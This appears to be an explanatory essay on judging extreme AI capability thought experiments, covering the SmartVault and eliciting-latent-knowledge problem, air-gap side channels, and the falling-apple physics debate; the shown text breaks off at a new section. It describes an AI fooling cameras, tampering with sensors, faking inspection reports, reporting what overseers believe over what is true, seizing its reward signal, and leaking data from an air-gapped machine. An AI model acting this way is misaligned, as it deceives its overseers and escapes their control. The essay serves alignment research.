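# How Plausible Are Extreme AI Capability Scenarios? Thought Experiments and the Ways of Judging Them

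## What capability thought experiments claim and what can be asked of them

In a capability thought experiment, a writer imagines an AI performing a specific feat and uses the case to support a claim about AI. The AI is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Such cases have appeared in debates about AI risk since at least the 2000s, and people still disagree about how much they prove.

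Three thought experiments come up often. In one, an AI runs the security of a vault. The cameras show a diamond on its pedestal, but the diamond is gone, because the AI found a plan that fools the cameras. In another, the AI's keepers rely on an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all networks, and the AI gets a signal out anyway. The third comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though "as a hypothesis" and perhaps not the leading one. Some retellings drop that qualifier and have the AI deduce the laws of physics from a single frame.

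Much of the confusion about these stories comes from mixing up feasibility and likelihood. Feasibility is whether anyone or anything could do the feat with stated knowledge, tools and time, while likelihood is how probable it is that the feat would happen. For example, picking the lock on a given front door is feasible for thousands of people, but it is unlikely that any of them will do it tonight.

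A precedent is a case in which people or nature have already done the feat or something close to it. Precedents are good evidence that a feat is feasible, and they often support lower-bound arguments, which claim that an AI could do at least as much as has already been done. For example, if a few researchers did something in a year with a laptop, then a system with the same equipment that is better than they are at everything relevant should be able to do it too. This leaves open whether the system would want to do it or would find something easier to do instead.

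### Prediction, illustration, counterexample

The same story can do quite different jobs, and how plausible it has to be depends on the job.

A writer may mean a scenario as a prediction that it, or something very near it, will happen or has a real chance of happening. The scenario should then be judged by how likely it is, and each added detail makes it less likely. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to work, succeeds about 35 percent of the time, so showing that each step is feasible does little to support the prediction. An AI that could retry a failed step or switch plans would do better, which is one reason this arithmetic rarely settles the argument.

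More often the writer means "something like this". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is unusually open about this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes at length how well a world with powerful AI might go. He gives many specifics because he thinks a concrete vision advances the discussion more than a hedged one, and he hopes to capture the flavour of the future even if most details turn out wrong. Refuting one detail does little to discredit such an illustration. Its plausibility depends on the whole family of cases it stands for, so a critic does better to look for an obstacle that they all share. For a rapid cancer cure, such an obstacle might be that every version has to wait for cells to grow.

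The vault is a counterexample from a kind of game in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A "builder" proposes a way of training an AI to report honestly, and a "breaker" describes a case in which the training fails. If that case is logically consistent and physically possible, the proposal fails, "regardless of how likely that is". Christiano and colleagues use this worst-case analysis because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could break soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

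A counterexample is therefore easy to defend, but it establishes little. A successful one shows that a safeguard isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. Writers go wrong when they defend a scenario by one standard and then draw a conclusion that requires a stricter one. Showing that physics doesn't rule a scenario out may be enough for a counterexample, but it gives almost no support to a prediction. Critics make the reverse mistake when they dismiss a counterexample as far-fetched.

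### "Intelligence is not magic"

The standard complaint about all these scenarios is that intelligence is not magic. Getting things done also takes data, tools, materials, time and the cooperation of other people, and a shortage of any one of them can stop a project however clever the planner is. A scenario that describes only the planner's intelligence leaves out most of what the project needs.

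People who expect a great deal from AI also make this point. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" but says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Amodei compares the situation to an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. In a later interview, excerpted in the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some things than 100 million geniuses.

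Kevin Kelly, writing on the blog The Technium, saw no evidence for five assumptions, including the idea that intelligence can expand without limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), want to replace the "slippery" notion of superintelligence with two separate ones, capability and power. A scenario can show that a system is very capable without showing that it is in a position to do anything. On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

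*The Futility of Intelligence*, another LessWrong post, offers a test for the weakest scenarios. The reader deletes the word "intelligence" from the scenario, or replaces it with "magic", and checks whether any content is lost. Without the word, one of the post's examples reads: "The AI is going to take over the world by inventing nanotechnology." This loses nothing, because the word was used in place of a mechanism.

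A scenario that fails this test is incomplete but not necessarily infeasible. Amodei also rejects the opposite extreme, the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Many of the bottlenecks hold only in the short run. For example, researchers who cannot speed up an animal experiment may eventually find a way to learn the same thing in a dish.

The usual reply to the complaint that such scenarios sound like magic is that people are poor judges of what counts as magic. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds to the AI researcher François Chollet's charge that believers in runaway AI credit intelligence with "almost supernatural capabilities". He answers that this phrase describes humans rather well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the world of 2017 would have looked magical to someone from 1517.

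Some living experts can do things that most people, asked beforehand, would have said nobody could do. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (Expertium, 2025) starts with Trevor Rainbolt, a star of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a Street View photo was taken. In one eight-minute video, Rainbolt correctly places a photo of plain blue sky in Indonesia and recognises Jordan from the pavement. Rainbolt can also name the country after seeing a photo for a tenth of a second.

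One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Intelligence Is Not Magic* objected that the Rainbolt video is heavily cherry-picked, that Rainbolt attributes his skill largely to deliberate practice, and that dozens of players are better. Another made what seems a more serious objection, that most such skills confer hardly any power. Expertium's other examples include an artist who drew New York in detail after a 20-minute helicopter flight and a chess champion who plays ten games blindfolded. A camera can do the first and a chess engine the second, and owning both would not give anyone much power. The only example that involves real power is the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, whose empire kept running while he was in prison, but he had money for bribes and a brother outside running the business.

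Defenders of the essay answered that one person with one uncanny skill is a curiosity, but a system with all such skills at once, running in many copies, would be more than that. They may well be right, but this is a further claim about how skills combine, and Rainbolt's skill is not evidence for it. His skill does show that being unable to see how anyone could do something is a weak reason for calling it infeasible.

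Scott Alexander tried an AI model on the same sort of task in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). He begins with the chimpanzee again, which thinks it is safe up a tree because it cannot conceive of a helicopter. He asks whether anything is still as far beyond human imagination as helicopters are beyond a chimp's. Humans may already be able to imagine most of what a smarter mind might build, as they imagine starships, even if they cannot build it themselves. Alexander gave six pictures to o3, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. All but one were personal photos that were not online.

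The model correctly placed a pile of rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal and a featureless plain in the right region of the Texas–New Mexico border, though its more specific guess for the plain was off by 110 miles. It got a dorm room, a close-up of a lawn and a suburban house wrong. Shown a picture of the Mekong that looked like a brown rectangle, it guessed the Ganges and ranked the Mekong fourth. It cited clues a person could follow, such as vegetation and rock type, and Alexander came away slightly calmer. Six pictures don't establish a limit on what later systems can do, but they suggest that a feat that looks like magic can have an ordinary explanation, and that it fails when the picture contains too little information.

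### Five questions for any scenario

Arguing about magic in general will not settle a particular case. It helps to put more specific questions to it.

1. Does known physics allow it? A "no" ends the discussion, but most of the famous scenarios pass, and passing is less impressive than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reckon that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times at most. Allow a thousand switches in a row for every firing, and a factor of at least 10,000 remains. They offer this as a point about what is physically possible, and it contains no instructions for building such a mind.

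2. Is the needed information available? Cleverness cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the data. Amodei's example is particle physics, where ingenious people have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. In chaotic systems, even an extremely powerful AI could predict only a little further ahead than people and computers can now.

3. Are the tools and materials available? An AI on a server has no hands. It may be able to order supplies, direct people and operate laboratory equipment over the internet, in which case a good deal depends on who is willing to sell to it or work for it.

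4. Is there time, against opposition? Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. In the hostile scenarios there are also people who may notice what is going on. A plan that would work in ten undisturbed years may be hopeless in ten days with someone reaching for the plug.

5. Does the argument need this feat, or would a weaker one do? A critic can spend many pages demolishing nanotechnology in an argument that would go through just as well with bribery and stolen passwords. Yudkowsky and Soares think that quite small advantages can be enough for dominance, and cite the Spanish conquistadors. If they are right, refuting the most exotic scenario leaves their conclusion standing. But anyone who retreats to the weaker feat then has to show that the weaker feat is enough.

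For the disconnected computer, almost every one of these questions has a different answer. Information can physically leave the machine, because a running computer gives off light, heat, sound and radio noise. Any of these can serve as a side channel, an unintended physical trace of a computation that carries information. Security researchers have already made a computer with no network connection send out radio signals on mobile-phone frequencies.

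Information is more of a problem, because the AI has to know something about the machine it runs on and about what might pick up its signal, and the people confining it may not have told it. Equipment is a bigger problem still, because a signal needs a receiver. In the researchers' demonstration, the receiver was a nearby phone that they had already compromised, which an AI with no outside accomplice would not have.

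The time needed depends on how much data the AI is trying to get out. At an assumed 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second. A one-terabyte file, roughly the size a large AI model might be, takes about 250 years, and people might stop the transfer in that time by banning phones from the room.

Whether the radio signal matters depends on the claim being tested. The scenario is a good counterexample to the claim that an air gap guarantees isolation, and the precedent makes it stronger than a mere possibility. It also refutes the claim that a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems, is secure by definition, since one physically possible leak is enough. As a prediction of how an AI would escape, it is much weaker and largely irrelevant, because most AI systems in use run on computers connected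 to the internet, and people give them passwords.

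## Scenarios that only need to be possible: the SmartVault

The vault with the missing diamond is the most fully developed of the scenarios that only need to be possible. Christiano and colleagues call it the SmartVault and use it to pose a problem they named eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train an AI to report what it has worked out about the world when the people training it can't check the answer. "Latent" knowledge is information in the AI's internal calculations that its ordinary output leaves out.

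### How the diamond disappears

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI runs it.

This AI is built around a predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would record if the vault took those actions. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose video has the highest predicted rating.

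Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the result on the screen. One sequence might end with the diamond on its pedestal and another with a convincing fake there, and the two videos would look equally good. If the thief is hard to stop, fooling the camera may be the easier way to get a good video, and the search may well pick a plan that does so. This can happen without the AI wanting the diamond or wishing anyone harm, because its designers told it to find plans that look good on camera.

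The predictor must have represented the trick somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

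### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter has to learn from examples, and people can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened. The simplest approach is to train the reporter on a vault run by a weak AI, whose plans are easy to follow and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. A reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these easy cases might keep doing so when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight.

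The trouble is that at least two very different reporters would pass the training. A "direct translator" looks up the relevant facts in the predictor's internal model and puts them into human terms. A "human simulator" takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Here is how each would answer the question about the diamond:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Among the training examples? |
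|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | Obvious tampering | No | No | Yes |
| A thief makes an undetectable swap | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The two reporters give the same answers in every training example, so they have the same loss, and training does not favour the honest one. They differ only on the undetectable swap, which is missing from the examples because nobody could label it correctly. If people labelled one by accident, they would write "yes", and the direct translator's answer would be counted as wrong. Any mistake by the labellers favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

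Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a different reporter, and they consider that uncertainty reason enough to look for a better method.

### The builder, the breaker and the rule of admission

They look for one by playing the game between a builder and a breaker. Each of the breaker's test cases is a hypothetical world that specifies how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter the proposed training method should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If that fails, the builder needs a new method.

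Suppose the builder proposes that a trusted person should operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the video with what really happened. The camera's software might have 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer loses marks. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100. That reporter gets full marks in training but fails later, when a stronger AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

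The builder might then have AI assistants teach people new science until they understand everything the predictor has learned. But a solution has to use about as much computing power as the unsafe system it replaces, and the breaker points out that machine training may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computing power than anything like human investigation would need. The builder could also penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker then imagines a predictor whose model of the world is so large that translating from it is even more complicated than simulating a human.

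All these replies depend on the rule that a test case only has to be consistent and physically possible. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar line in *Reasons and Persons*, in a passage quoted in *Experiment THIS!*, an essay on thought experiments. He distinguishes "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, from cases that are only technically impossible. The breaker may use a technically impossible case but not a deeply impossible one.

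The breaker also has to show that the AI gave a plainly wrong answer even though it knew the right one. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is a clear enough case, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years is too ambiguous, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it was stolen.

Stories do sometimes fail under this rule. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes one in which an AI predicts everything by simulating physics in fine detail. The story turned out to be impossible, because the computer is part of the world and would have to simulate itself. Christiano repaired it by having the AI use shortcuts for some parts of the world while still reasoning in terms unfamiliar to people, and this version posed the same difficulty as the original. He says he included such an exotic example partly to show how far he is willing to stretch the word "plausible".

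The builder was offering a guarantee, which even an unlikely exception would break. The objection "No AI could be that clever" therefore fails if it means only that such an AI is unlikely. To defeat the test case, the objector has to show that no AI could possibly do it. The alternative is to state an assumption, such as "no AI trained this way will ever find a weakness that its overseers have missed", and accept that the guarantee depends on it.

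The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this usually happens, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is eavesdropping.

The AI also needs to be less clever than the objection implies. Its plan only has to get past the people watching and the sensors they have installed. A fairly ordinary system could get the diamond out of a vault with one camera and an inattentive guard.

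*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns against confusing several different reasons for assuming the worst. The distinction matters for the SmartVault. The search over plans selects whatever looks best on camera, so a good enough search will find tampering plans even though they are rare among all possible plans. The process that trains the reporter doesn't select for deceptive reporters in the same way. If only one in a thousand of the reporters it might produce were a human simulator, many people would accept the risk, but the worst-case rule would still reject the method.

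The drawback of the rule is that it yields no probabilities. The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the SmartVault, acknowledges this in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, where ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge. It claims only that certain failures are possible, and adds that estimating their probability would be interesting but is a different job. The original report gives some probabilities, but they are about the research, not the failures. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and 25 percent that major progress would come within a year.

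Readers still mistake the breaker's stories for forecasts. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay about the game, gives the example of an AI that learns to seize control of its own reward signal. Readers of the literature could easily conclude that researchers are confident this will happen, when their point is that rewards alone can't rule it out. The essay suggests a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder claims only that a method will probably work and states the assumptions that make each failure unlikely.

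One commenter on the essay still thought the game was misleading, because players drop an ordinary method as soon as someone imagines a danger, and after enough rounds they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter would rather run experiments to find out when ordinary training produces the feared result. This is a reasonable complaint about how researchers spend their time, but it doesn't make any particular counterexample less valid.

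### More cameras, hidden cameras and careless thieves

Better objections deal with the theft itself. The most obvious is that the owner could install more and better sensors until fooling them all is harder than guarding the diamond. A search for plans that produce good-looking video would then find one that guards the diamond before one that fools the sensors.

One suggestion was to put a tag containing a cryptographic secret inside the diamond, and have the tag prove between consecutive camera frames that it still holds the secret. A thief who wanted to fake the video would have to extract the secret, or connect the real tag to the fake scene, within a fraction of a second. That is physically possible, but it may be beyond any real thief. But someone has to put the tag into the diamond and be sure that it is there, which brings back the problem of trusting the sensors.

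Christiano and colleagues agree that having many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. Whether the sensors are good enough depends on the particular sensors and the particular AI, and sensors that are good enough now may not be as AI improves. They also dislike the idea that an owner has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system. Sending a person to look doesn't solve the problem in the worst case, where the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

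These replies are convincing if the aim is a guarantee, but they are weaker for an actual vault, since every bank relies on locks that some possible burglar could open.

Another idea is to hide some of the sensors from the AI. In the Alignment Research Center's version, people see the hidden sensors' readings before they label the training examples, so they notice tampering that the main camera misses. The reply is that the human simulator can learn to predict all the sensors and say what a person who had seen every reading would believe. The AI may notice the hidden sensors, or guess where they are from the owner's past habits.

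Another version drops the reporter and compares the hidden sensors with the main camera. The search is scored only on what the main camera shows, so it gains no credit for fooling other sensors and won't do so if that takes any extra effort. This version is harder to dismiss because the alarm works even when nobody understands the plan. But a fake scene staged for a dozen known cameras may also fool a hidden one beside them. Repeated use also weakens the alarm. If the owner adjusts the AI after every alarm and tries again, the process gradually selects for plans that don't set it off, so the absence of an alarm becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

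The thief may also know too little about the diamond. If it has a tiny flaw that the thief hasn't noticed, the fake video won't show it, and a comparison with earlier footage will reveal the theft. This works only if such footage exists and the thief can't copy the picture from the diamond itself. A thief who can copy it could produce a video identical to the real one.

The owner could also investigate afterwards, perhaps by asking another AI to design an experiment such as an x-ray of the room. The Alignment Research Center responds with its most far-fetched case, in which tiny machines have replaced everything in the room and can imitate the result of almost any test. If someone breaks an egg, the machines supply the cracking sound and the yolk. The Center also describes a less exotic case, in which the AI finds each new sensor and tampers with it too.

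An AI that people ask to expose tampering might fake the evidence in a vault that no one has tampered with. Checking how long the evidence takes to produce, on the theory that real tampering is quicker to expose than to invent, could fail when the tampering is thorough. Suppose that 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps would then take 10 steps to undo, which looks suspicious. But tampering that took 1,100 steps would take 100 steps to undo, about as long as faking the evidence from scratch, so the check could not tell it from a case with no tampering.

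In the January and February after the report came out, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One prizewinning idea relies on the gap between camera frames. A thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the thief takes about two thousandths of a second, which fits between two frames, so the camera doesn't record the screen going up.

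The world hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world barely changes. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but may greatly change the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

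The judges did make one distinction that resembles a judgement of likelihood. Some counterexamples relied only on what the judges had already assumed, and proposals open to these got at most an honourable mention. Others needed an extra pessimistic assumption about the world, and a proposal that forced the breaker to make one could win a prize. This ranks the counterexamples roughly by how much has to go wrong, but the judges did not assign a probability to any of them.

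### What the 2026 theorem proves

The game deals with one method at a time, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a whole class of methods. The paper represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph of how facts about the world, the AI's decision and its score affect one another. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers want to know whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so the score they give can't depend on it directly.

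The paper distinguishes truth from honesty. A truthful answer gives the actual value of the thing in question. An honest answer gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if

P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | observations)

for every alternative *y*′, where P stands for the AI's own probabilities. A football referee who believes a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that isn't truthful.

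Friedl and colleagues also generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider most likely, whether the evaluator is a person or a program. They prove two theorems about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every "robustly capable" AI is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable AI is one that gets the best possible score under any change in conditions.
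- Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between all the AIs that do best in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The word "may" is important, and the paper's title is much stronger than the theorem. The theorem rules out only certainty. A method that produced an honest AI 999 times out of 1,000 would be compatible with it.

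A lot also depends on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others with the same score, such as simpler ones. Christiano and colleagues tried penalties meant to use such preferences to favour honesty, and the theorem doesn't show that these attempts must fail.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the possibility that the AI thinks in concepts people don't have, which the original report treats as a core difficulty. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, and they leave feedback from inspecting the AI's internal workings to future research.

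The theorem about predictable mistakes may be the more worrying of the two in practice, because human labels contain many such mistakes. But it applies to an idealised AI that does as well as possible in every situation, and no real system does that.

People are meanwhile trying methods that might work but come with no guarantee. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and letting its answers depend on that quality. In use, the model is supposed to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. Experiments could test whether it then gives the true answer or only the one an unusually careful human would give.

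### What philosophers ask of imagined cases

Philosophers have long argued about the far-fetched examples common in discussions of ethics and personal identity. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) defends such cases and says readers should judge them by their role in an argument. It compares the usual criticisms to asking whether a social science experiment's conclusion holds within the experiment and whether it carries over to anything outside. The reasoning within the SmartVault scenario is hard to fault, and most of the disagreement is about how much it shows about real systems.

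The philosopher of science John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and is exactly as good as the argument that remains without them. The SmartVault does well by this standard. Without the diamond and the thief, its argument is that a score based only on cases people can judge cannot distinguish between two reporters that differ only on cases people can't judge. This argument does not involve a genius. Someone who accepted Norton's view would look for more or less the theorems that Friedl and colleagues provide.

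In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes objected to thought experiments that change one fact and leave the background unspecified. If people could split in two like amoebas, a reader would need to know how often it happened and how it had affected marriage and promises. Christiano and colleagues do specify the background their argument needs, which is how the predictor reasons and how people answer questions. They remark that most other facts, such as who is president, make no difference.

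The theft is much vaguer. A world with AI that can steal a diamond undetectably would probably also have locks and guards designed by AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar complaint about forecasts of dangerous AI in his 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He mentions the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. As a forecast, the SmartVault has the same fault, because it places one advanced technology in a world that has otherwise barely changed.

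In "How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?" (2011), Jakob Elster considers the complaint that moral principles are meant for this world, so it doesn't matter if bizarre examples show them failing in another. This complaint seems even stronger against the SmartVault, because a training method only has to work on the AI systems people actually build. Christiano and colleagues would answer that nobody yet knows what future systems will be like inside, and a method that works for all possible ones avoids having to guess.

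Elster also objects that people's intuitions about very strange cases are unreliable. The SmartVault scenario hardly relies on such intuitions, since everyone agrees that a stolen diamond is no longer on its pedestal. It does rely on them for the claim that the predictor "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues list some signs of knowledge but admit that they have no formal definition of it.

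Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for a story that produces a gut reaction, and he later recommended "turning the knobs", which means changing the details to see whether the reaction survives. The reaction survives if the diamond is replaced with computer code, as in one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, where an AI learns from an engineer's labels and might learn either to find the bugs or to predict what the engineer would call a bug. But the problem disappears if the AI is too weak to make plans that get past the people watching, because the two reporters then agree with each other in use as well as in training. So the scenario needs an AI that can outwit its overseers, who may not be very good, but it doesn't need one with unlimited intelligence.

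### Can anyone refute such a story?

Brooks's more basic objection is that claims about very powerful AI can't be falsified. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it play music, do sums and display pages of his own *Principia*. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he couldn't know its limits. He might expect it to run forever without recharging, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. People are in the same position with technology far beyond their own, and Brooks writes that an argument that treats future technology as magic "can never be refuted." When he doubted the dangers of advanced AI, people told him that he didn't understand how powerful it would be.

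Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2017 he wrote that a program able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering how far a person can throw a Frisbee, which current models do easily. But his charge doesn't depend on that evidence, and it is fair against anyone who responds to every obstacle by making the imagined AI smarter.

It is less fair when applied to the SmartVault. The breaker has to say what the AI does and what it knows, and the story fails if the details contradict each other or the laws of physics. Christiano had to withdraw his story of a computer that simulates the whole world for this reason. A builder can also win by finding a training method for which nobody can construct a failure.

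Brooks has a stronger case against the tiny machines that can fake the result of any experiment. The story defines them so that no observation could expose them, and the Alignment Research Center leaves the builder to prove that they are impossible. His criticism would be fair if someone cited them as a reason to expect a theft. They are less of a problem as an exception to a guarantee, because the builder can add the condition that nobody is able to build such machines, and whether that condition holds is a question about physics and engineering.

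## Limits set by information, chaos, computation and physics

Some feats are impossible for any intelligence, and a scenario that requires one fails no matter how intelligent its AI is. People who raise this objection can often cite a theorem or a calculation, which makes their case stronger than an argument about magic. But the theorem usually rules out a perfect version of the feat, such as an exact prediction or a checker that never errs, and the scenario may need only a fairly good one.

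### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines stars flickering in a pattern that encodes pictures of about four million bits each. A world full of Einsteins has ten years to study each picture, and it works out much of the physics behind them. Yudkowsky concludes that real scientists use only a small part of the information they receive. He illustrates this with a falling apple, but claims only that general relativity would come up as a hypothesis.

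titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, attacks a stronger claim. On this reading, a superintelligence that had seen three frames and nothing else would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list. One frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would be enough to make general relativity fairly likely. titotal admits that the passage can bear a weaker meaning, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the AI could use them.

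The difference between the two claims shows up in the arithmetic. Yudkowsky's yardstick is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference that treats every hypothesis as a computer program for producing the observations. Each extra bit in the shortest such program halves the hypothesis's starting weight. If general relativity takes *k* bits more than Newton's theory, then

odds of general relativity against Newton = 2⁻ᵏ × P(frames | general relativity) / P(frames | Newton)

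With *k* = 20, the odds on general relativity start at about one in a million. The frames can improve those odds only if the two theories predict different frames, and for a falling apple the predictions hardly differ. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The fraction on the right is therefore almost exactly 1, and the odds stay at about one in a million whether there are three frames or three thousand.

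Newton's theory itself is hard enough to get. Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third gives its acceleration. At 30 frames a second, the third position is about a centimetre from where a steady speed would have put it, which a webcam can see. But "things speed up on the way down" is a long way from "every mass attracts every other mass". To see the attraction directly, the AI might watch two apples. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

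*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's post has 2 × 10⁻¹², which is about ten times too small, apparently because it reuses the figure for the force without dividing by the mass. Two other numbers in the post inherit the mistake. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after a little over a day, not five days, and in ten seconds each would move about 13 angstroms, not one. (An angstrom is roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.)

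The conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. Between the first frame and the third, each apple moves towards the other by less than a thousandth of an atom's width. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons by titotal's estimate, which is billions of times the gravitational pull between the apples. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

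The video shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. To explain this with Newton's law, the AI has to suppose that an object out of shot is about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple. titotal thinks the AI would favor simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an awkward example, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the fact that no one can tell from a falling apple whether the room is resting on a planet or accelerating through space.

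Defenders of the apple claim reply with an argument from idealised induction. The known laws of physics are short, perhaps less than a kilobyte when written as a program, while three uncompressed frames from a cheap webcam take up almost three megabytes. On average, a bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but a few million halvings would be far more than needed to pick out a kilobyte of laws. Some defenders also doubt that *k* is large. Einstein's equation is compact for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space, and Solomonoff induction penalises programs for their length but not for their running time.

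The rejoinder is that a program that reproduces the pixels needs more than the laws. It must also contain rules linking the laws to the picture, which specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples lit from one side. These rules could be far longer than the laws, so the best overall program might have stranger physics and simpler linking rules. The two pictures in titotal's post, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

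Nobody has worked out how long the linking rules would be, so the dispute about ideal induction remains open. Most of those three megabytes are also redundant, because successive frames are nearly the same, and much of the remaining data describes the spots on one apple.

The ideal method is no guide to what a buildable machine could do, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs a kilobyte long and no computer could try them all. A real system would have to think of general relativity the way people did, by exploring mathematics and noticing that some of it might describe a world. Yudkowsky's better argument is that Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. That makes the literal claim believable, but it also makes the apple almost irrelevant, because the system could have had the idea before the first frame. The stronger claim fails because the frames don't contain the evidence.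 Experiments can answer the separate question of whether a trained language model can rediscover relativity.

### Twelve bounces

In the apple case, the evidence never reached the camera. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even evidence that the camera records may soon become useless for prediction.

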